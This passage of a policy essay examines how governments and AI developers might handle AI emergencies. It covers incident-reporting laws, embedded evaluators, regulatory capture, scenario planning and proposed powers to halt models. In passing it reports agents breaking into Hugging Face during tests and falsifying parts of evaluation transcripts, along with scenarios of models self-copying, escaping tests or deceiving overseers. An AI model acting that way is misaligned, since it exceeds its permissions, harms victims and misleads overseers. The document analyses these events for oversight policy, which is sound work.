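The EU duty covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. It sets no reporting deadline in days, so the code of practice does.

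These deadlines look strict compared with the 29 days OpenAI went without disclosing the Medicare breach. But neither that breach nor Anthropic's three incidents would clearly have counted under California's law, because nobody was injured and no model deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The Hugging Face case is arguable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were being tested on hacking rather than deception, so the law's exception for tests designed to elicit deception might not apply. OpenAI could still argue that such small falsifications did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's law closely follows California's, so its shorter deadline does not help with events outside the definition.

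The EU code covers cyberattacks, which brings it closer to what happened in 2026. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, also took part, so the exemption might not have covered the whole incident.

Under all of these rules, the report goes to a government office, and the developer does not have to tell the organisation its model broke into. California's reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year. A hospital could not tell from these summaries whether a company's agent had been in its network.

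### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without the company's editorial control. Later that month, leading US developers accepted the idea of independent auditors in a voluntary accord at the White House.

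The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals, and the information that matters for judging a model's risk is often what a rival would want. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential material.

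Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

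OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under Apollo's agreement, the most fully described, six of its people will spend four months checking claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, for example that training did not reward such behaviour and that monitoring would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it confirms it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it.

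In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because they get selected materials rather than an employee's access. He is right about the difference, although a first phase may reasonably start with less access.

On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to make much of this compulsory. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, lists five proposed rules:

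- Developers would assess the risks of training and using models internally as well as releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests.
- Evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones.
- The pace of development would depend on progress in safeguards, with a power to block models that get too far ahead.

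Anthropic plans to try a waiting period of its own, but of 14 days.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual outcome, because a firm gains far more from a favourable rule than any single member of the public loses.

AI companies choose their evaluators, negotiate the terms and sometimes pay the bill. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, cites critics who compare this arrangement to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis. Mowshowitz describes a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have overridden much state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model.

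Countrywide is an example of what can happen when a bank chooses its regulator. In 2007 the company, then a giant of the US mortgage market, changed its legal form, which moved it to a regulator with a gentler reputation. It nearly failed within the year. Regulators can also be captured without lobbying. A 2009 review of the New York Fed by David Beim, a finance professor, found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks they worked in. Evaluators who work beside an AI developer's staff for months could easily become too deferential as well.

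Amodei answered one such critic, Nathan Calvin, by pointing to things Anthropic had done at some disadvantage to itself, including supporting SB 53, holding back Mythos and backing limits on exports to China. He added that anyone could suggest a hidden motive for each of them. He has a point, but a sincere company may still write a rule that suits it. His 30 November proposal is a better reply, because it would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones and keep companies that followed the rules liable for harm. Those two provisions remove much of what an industry trying to capture its regulator would want. The motive for backing export controls is harder to judge, since they would protect both the public's time to prepare and Anthropic's lead over Chinese competitors.

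Few people outside the companies know how to examine a frontier model, so the alternative to industry involvement is less clear than critics sometimes suggest. Bank examiners can rely on industry money because the fees are compulsory and go to the agency, so a bank that dislikes a finding cannot stop paying. A levy on developers could fund AI evaluators in the same way, so they would not depend on contracts with the companies they assess.

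### Fast reporting and resident inspectors in the 2026 cases

If developers had been required to give notice within 24 hours of knowing about an incident, Australia would have learned of the breach on 13 August, 28 days earlier than it did but still eight weeks after it happened. Anthropic's victims would have heard two days sooner, and Hugging Face would have heard no sooner.

Starting the reporting period earlier would matter more. Under a trigger like the one in the health regulations, developers would report events that *may* mean their models have got past their limits. The alert of 27 June fits that description, so OpenAI would have had to tell an agency by 28 June, 13 days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agency might not have asked OpenAI to stop the test, since the company's own responders looked at similar facts and let it continue.

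A loose reporting trigger produces many false alarms. The WHO has said that it screens about 7,000 signals a month and investigates about 30, which it can manage because it has dedicated screening staff. An AI agency would need similar staff, or its reports would be checked only once a day. It would also need a private channel to victims, so that it could warn them about an unrepaired flaw without first alerting criminals.

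Inspectors could shorten the longer delay, the one before anybody knows about an incident. But nobody can read billions of agent runs, so an evaluator inside OpenAI would depend on the company's monitoring almost as much as the company does. The evaluator might be most useful testing that monitoring, for example by planting a harmless breach and timing how long staff take to notice it and tell the right person. In May 2026, detection went well but reporting to the right person did not.

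Officials at Lehman were looking for a shortage of cash while the firm was hiding debt. An evaluator assigned to check a list of agreed claims could miss the next problem in the same way. The person who knew about Repo 105 was an employee, so private conversations with staff may be more useful to an inspector than any number of files. Apollo's terms restrict these conversations most. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling confidential information, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if it is right, colleagues who have heard the story may hesitate to tell an evaluator what they have seen.

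## Plans, exercises and emergency laws

An evaluator who finds a danger at an AI developer has to tell someone with the power to act. Governments usually set out who has that power in emergency plans and laws, but many of these were poorly suited to the pandemic in 2020.

### The influenza plan and the MERS exercise

Britain faced COVID-19 with a strategy officials had written in 2011 for pandemic influenza. They assumed nobody could stop a new virus from spreading through the country, so they planned for the consequences, such as crowded hospitals and absent workers. The government had stockpiled influenza antivirals, which do nothing against a coronavirus. It had no plan for a lockdown or for tracing contacts on a national scale, and ministers improvised both in spring 2020.

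In February 2016, officials rehearsed a scenario closer to COVID-19 in an exercise called Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS in England. Participants asked for a comparison of quarantine and self-isolation, including for contacts without symptoms. A much larger exercise that October, Cygnus, went back to influenza, and the 2011 strategy was still in force in 2020. The failure was therefore partly the narrow choice of scenario and partly that the government did not change its plan after rehearsing a more relevant scenario.

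The UK chooses what to prepare for by ranking risks by likelihood and impact. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the ranking leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and any that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. Both limits are hard to apply to advanced AI, because experts disagree widely about when it will arrive. American planning was instead skewed toward terrorism, which featured in 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used in the mid-2000s.

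### A pilot that samples scenarios

Mengesha and colleagues instead chose their scenarios by a rule. They took four dangers (loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks) and picked three dimensions for each, with two possible values per dimension. For cyberattacks, the dimensions were whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the capability, and whether the system acts alone or waits for a human to approve the important step.

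Three such dimensions give eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2). The team looked for a published scenario for each combination and chose the most severe if several fitted. A planner who follows this rule has to consider an unintended attack by an autonomous system that only one company runs, even if deliberate attacks seem more likely. Hugging Face suffered roughly this kind of attack in July. The four kinds of danger have 32 combinations in total, but the finished library holds 28 scenarios, or 29 by another count in the same paper.

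The team then listed 65 government capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, raters first answer three questions about a capability:

- Does the scenario call for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then score its effectiveness and the harm it would do to others, each from 1 to 3.

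A decision rule turns these ratings into priorities. As an invented example, suppose a model has copied itself onto rented computers and threatens one country but not the world. Raters judge that cutting off its computing power would be decisive (3), that no other measure would work, and that the cloud provider's other customers would suffer significant but not severe harm (2).

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if | Does the cut-off count? |
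|---|---|---|
| No-regret | it helps at least partly and does no severe harm to others | Yes |
| Decisive-only | it changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm to others | Yes |
| Do-no-harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort | No |
| Load-bearing | it helps at least partly and nothing can replace it | Yes |
| Worst-case | it is load-bearing and the scenario threatens human survival | No |

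Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came top under nearly every rule, so a government could start on them before deciding how much risk to accept. Coordination seems to help almost everywhere but is rarely enough. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions met in one of the 28 scenarios and containing a deployed model met in nine.

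Loss of control was the most demanding danger. Some of its scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated, with no substitute for any. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one ready, it would have all 12 ready only 28% of the time (0.9^12). The gap between the capabilities that scenarios needed and those that a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where health and security agencies already have some of what they would need.

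These numbers are weak evidence because the team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Rating every capability once in each of the 28 scenarios would take 1,820 ratings.

Coordination may also rank high partly because of the method. Raters judged each capability as if the next step it depends on were already in place. Coordination depends on people who can contain the danger, so this assumption makes it look more useful than it is wherever those people lack the legal power to act. Mengesha had also argued for better coordination in an earlier paper. The team says the ranking is tentative, and a larger panel of outside experts might well change it.

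### China's general emergency system

China has a law that covers every kind of emergency and applies the same four phases to earthquakes and epidemics. In September 2025 TC260, a national standards committee, applied those phases to generative AI services and defined ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for each phase. During an emergency, developers would restrict access to the model and cloud providers would suspend the hardware it needs. Afterwards, investigators would look for causes without assigning blame, and staff would rehearse past incidents and near misses.

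A general system of this kind probably makes it easier to settle who is in charge. It does less to detect a dangerous capability, because China's existing AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security. Tests for catastrophic risk are still voluntary, and Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results. Western companies have also broken promises. Of the 20 companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, eight had not done so, including all three of the Chinese signatories that Zhang and colleagues checked.

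Chinese regulators have shown that they can act before a disaster. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or production data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. But the state controls those organizations, so restricting them is easier than stopping a developer. Nobody could withdraw the copies other people had downloaded.

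### The developers' private exercises

On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic event. According to the report, republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), the executives think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

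Much of this planning is about politics. The companies assume that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down after such an event but would struggle to do it. Many members of Congress do not understand the technology, the economy now depends heavily on data-centre construction, and open-weight models would stay in circulation whatever Congress did. The planners see no chance of regulation passing before such an event. They want to influence the laws Congress would turn to afterwards, and spend much of their effort educating its members.

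NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* describes two ways a catastrophic incident might start. A swarm of agents could escape from a company's internal tests, or somebody could find a new way to misuse an available model. The public could see the damage in both cases. A company's own plan would matter most when the emergency starts with a test result that only the company knows about, because nobody else could act. The companies may also rehearse that case without telling reporters.

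A Democratic aide told Axios that Washington can put party differences aside in a real crisis, and pointed to COVID-19 and 2008. The parties did so when Congress was spending money. The Senate passed the main relief law of March 2020 by 96 votes to 0, and TARP became law with votes from both parties, although the House had rejected an earlier version. The parties found it much harder to agree on new rules for banks. The Dodd-Frank Act came 22 months after Lehman's bankruptcy and had almost no Republican support. A law to shut down AI models would be more like Dodd-Frank than a relief law, because it would impose losses on particular companies.

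### How emergency lending and health alerts start

Mengesha and colleagues do not specify when a government should act, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Central banks and the WHO already have rules for when to act.

US law lets the Federal Reserve lend to firms that are not banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Congress never defined that phrase, so the Federal Reserve's board can act on its own judgement before any firm has failed. At least five board members must vote in favour, and the board needs evidence that borrowers cannot get adequate credit elsewhere. Congress narrowed the power after the AIG rescue. The Treasury secretary now has to approve each lending programme, and the board can no longer design one to save a single firm. Under the Federal Reserve's own rules, a programme ends after a year unless the board and the secretary renew it.

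The WHO's Director-General can declare an international emergency after hearing a committee of experts. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated response. Under the treaty, an event can be an occurrence that only creates a potential for disease, so a virus that escaped from a laboratory might qualify before anyone fell ill. In practice, the committee supported declaring a COVID-19 emergency only after people had fallen ill. It was divided on 23 January 2020 and agreed a week later, when there were fewer than 100 known cases and no known deaths outside China. The formal recommendations lapse after three months, but the Director-General can renew them, and the COVID-19 emergency lasted until May 2023.

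### Proposed powers to stop an AI model

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, released recommendations on 18 November 2026 that would give state officials an emergency power to halt an AI model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the imminent danger passed, and investigate afterwards. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom had ordered the work in September, two years after he vetoed a bill with some of the same measures, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

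According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, California would use the kill switch if a company refused to contain a system itself. The recommendations have no force until the legislature acts on them.

The officials could get their evidence from independent auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes mandatory outside testing during training, development and deployment. Licensed auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings, and the state might assign auditors so that companies could not choose their own. Officials could therefore learn of a dangerous capability before it hurts anyone.

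The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that reached the House on 23 July 2026, would create a similar power. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925. The House version would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models.

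Amodei's proposal of 30 November would not need an emergency. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes two ways he considered to slow the development of the most powerful models. The law could limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or it could forbid them to train or deploy a model above a certain level of capability without suitable safeguards. He prefers the second, with a regulator setting the levels.

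| | Evidence that starts it | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve lending | "Unusual and exigent circumstances" and no adequate credit elsewhere | Five board members and the Treasury secretary | After a year, unless they renew it |
| WHO emergency | An extraordinary event that could spread disease between countries | The Director-General, after expert advice | When the Director-General ends it |
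| California's recommendations | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of loss of control | State officials, subject to a court | When the imminent danger has passed |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary | No date reported |
| Amodei's proposal | A model above a set capability level without suitable safeguards | A regulator | When the safeguards are in place |

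The word "imminent" could exclude the discovery of a dangerous capability. Suppose a test shows that an unreleased model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, but nobody is known to be planning an attack. A court might well find that the possible harm, though catastrophic, was not imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent auditing of AI, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. California's wording is a little broader, because a serious risk of loss of control is enough on its own. That could cover the model in Wasil and colleagues' scenario, which is close to being able to deceive its overseers.

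The standard of proof should also depend on how much an order costs. In the example of a suspected theft of weights, a precaution that cost 1 and would prevent a loss of 60 was worthwhile at any chance above 1.7%. Holding back an unreleased model for a few weeks might cost about as little. If withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks rely on costs 20, preventing the same loss justifies it only above 33%. It is reasonable to demand proof of imminent catastrophe before the withdrawal, but that standard is far too strict for the short delay. The WHO's committee had a related difficulty in January 2020. It could only advise for or against declaring an emergency, and its members suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert.

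Amodei's approach avoids the word "imminent", but it needs a measure of capability that everyone accepts. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed their own limit on how far AI may exceed human ability, which companies would raise in steps as safety methods improved. They suggested tracking a model's intelligence by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. Perplexity also does not measure whether a model can break into a company network. OpenAI did not explain what the government would do, or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

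### Disputes over governors' powers

Officials can also declare an emergency too easily. Many US states let the governor declare a disaster for any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The governor can then suspend regulations, restrict movement or take over private property. Legislators wrote these laws mostly for floods and fires, but a governor could try to use them against an AI company.

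COVID-19 showed how such laws can fail. In April 2020 Michigan's legislature refused to extend the emergency that Governor Gretchen Whitmer had declared. She continued it under a 1945 law that did not require the legislature's consent. The state's supreme court struck that law down 4–3 in October, after she had governed under it for five months. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and legislators in Kentucky and Ohio passed limits too. The Cato Institute article argues that these reforms became needlessly partisan because they came after governors had used the powers.

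The article recommends four reforms, although it numbers only three:

- A governor would need objective, verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved.
- The legislature would have to ratify the declaration within a short period, such as 14 days.
- The declaration would expire on a fixed date, and each renewal would need a fresh vote and fresh evidence.
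- The law would list the powers available in an AI emergency and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as taking property.

The requirement for outside findings is hardest to meet in a capability discovery. The article says that a company's internal warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny, but its example of a suitable finding is an AI system's disruption of the power grid, which is harm that has already happened. An outside evaluator could instead repeat the company's test and confirm the result before anyone is harmed. The reform would then work, if the evaluator already had access to the model when the company raised the alarm.

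Fourteen days may be too short to test an AI capability before a legislature votes. Independent cryptographers needed about two weeks to assess Anthropic's lattice finding, and cryptography has an agreed way to measure an attack. A legislature might have to vote on a biological capability before outsiders had finished testing it, probably in closed session, since a public debate could help an attacker. The vote is still a useful check on the governor. If the evidence is incomplete, the legislature could approve a short renewal and vote again.

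### Anthropic's six-week delay

While these powers remain proposals, developers decide for themselves when to stop. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would start pre-training its next leading model in January instead of November. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety first.

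Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the lost time. The models it already sold were not affected.

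Mengesha and colleagues write that a company with duties to shareholders cannot bear the cost of slowing down alone. Anthropic announced a six-week delay only eleven days after selling shares to the public, so "cannot" is too strong. But six weeks is short, so this is weak evidence that a listed company would accept a long delay while its rivals carried on.

Outsiders largely had to rely on Anthropic's account of what had stopped. The company set the standard, announced the delay at the end of the month in which training was due to start, and will judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so an embedded evaluator with access to the computing records could check that none was under way. Checking how far the smaller projects had advanced the next model would be much harder.

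A developer can also end a pause too early. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests four days before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody outside the company had to agree that the problem was fixed. Amodei said that voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law would make every company comply.

### Deciders, scenarios and time limits

Naming the person who will decide in an emergency costs governments almost nothing, and the pilot study's results support doing so. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance. If Australia had done this, OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach might not have sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours.

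American proposals, however, name several deciders, so California's officials and the commerce secretary could both claim power over the same model. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the FRONTIER Act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, and the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress moved the power to Washington and the commerce secretary declined to use it, California might be unable to act even if its own officials found the evidence compelling. Legislators who name a decider therefore also have to settle whether anyone else may act if that person does not.

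Planning for many scenarios is sound advice, but the rule for choosing them can leave out important ones. Where possible, Mengesha and colleagues chose dangers with clear trigger events or tangible harm, because the start of such a crisis is easier to identify. They also assume that a government has reason to contain a system only once something has gone wrong. Discovering a dangerous capability before it causes harm fits neither the selection rule nor the assumption. They could add a fourth dimension, whether anyone has been harmed yet, but this would double the combinations from 32 to 64 and double the rating work. Limited working hours had already restricted the team to 13 capabilities.

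Time limits on emergency orders are harder to transfer from COVID-19 to AI. A wave of infections subsides, so a lockdown order that lapses after a few weeks may lapse at about the right time. An AI model does not become less capable while it is shut down, so if a shutdown order expired because legislators could not agree, the developer could put the same model back into service with nothing fixed.

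An emergency order can safely be short if an ordinary law takes over when it ends, for example by forbidding use of the model until it has the required safeguards. Amodei's proposal would supply such a law. That law would not be enough if the model's weights were stolen, because the developer's safeguards would not affect the thief's copy. Officials might want to search private data centres for that copy for years, and a legislature should have to vote regularly on whether they may continue.
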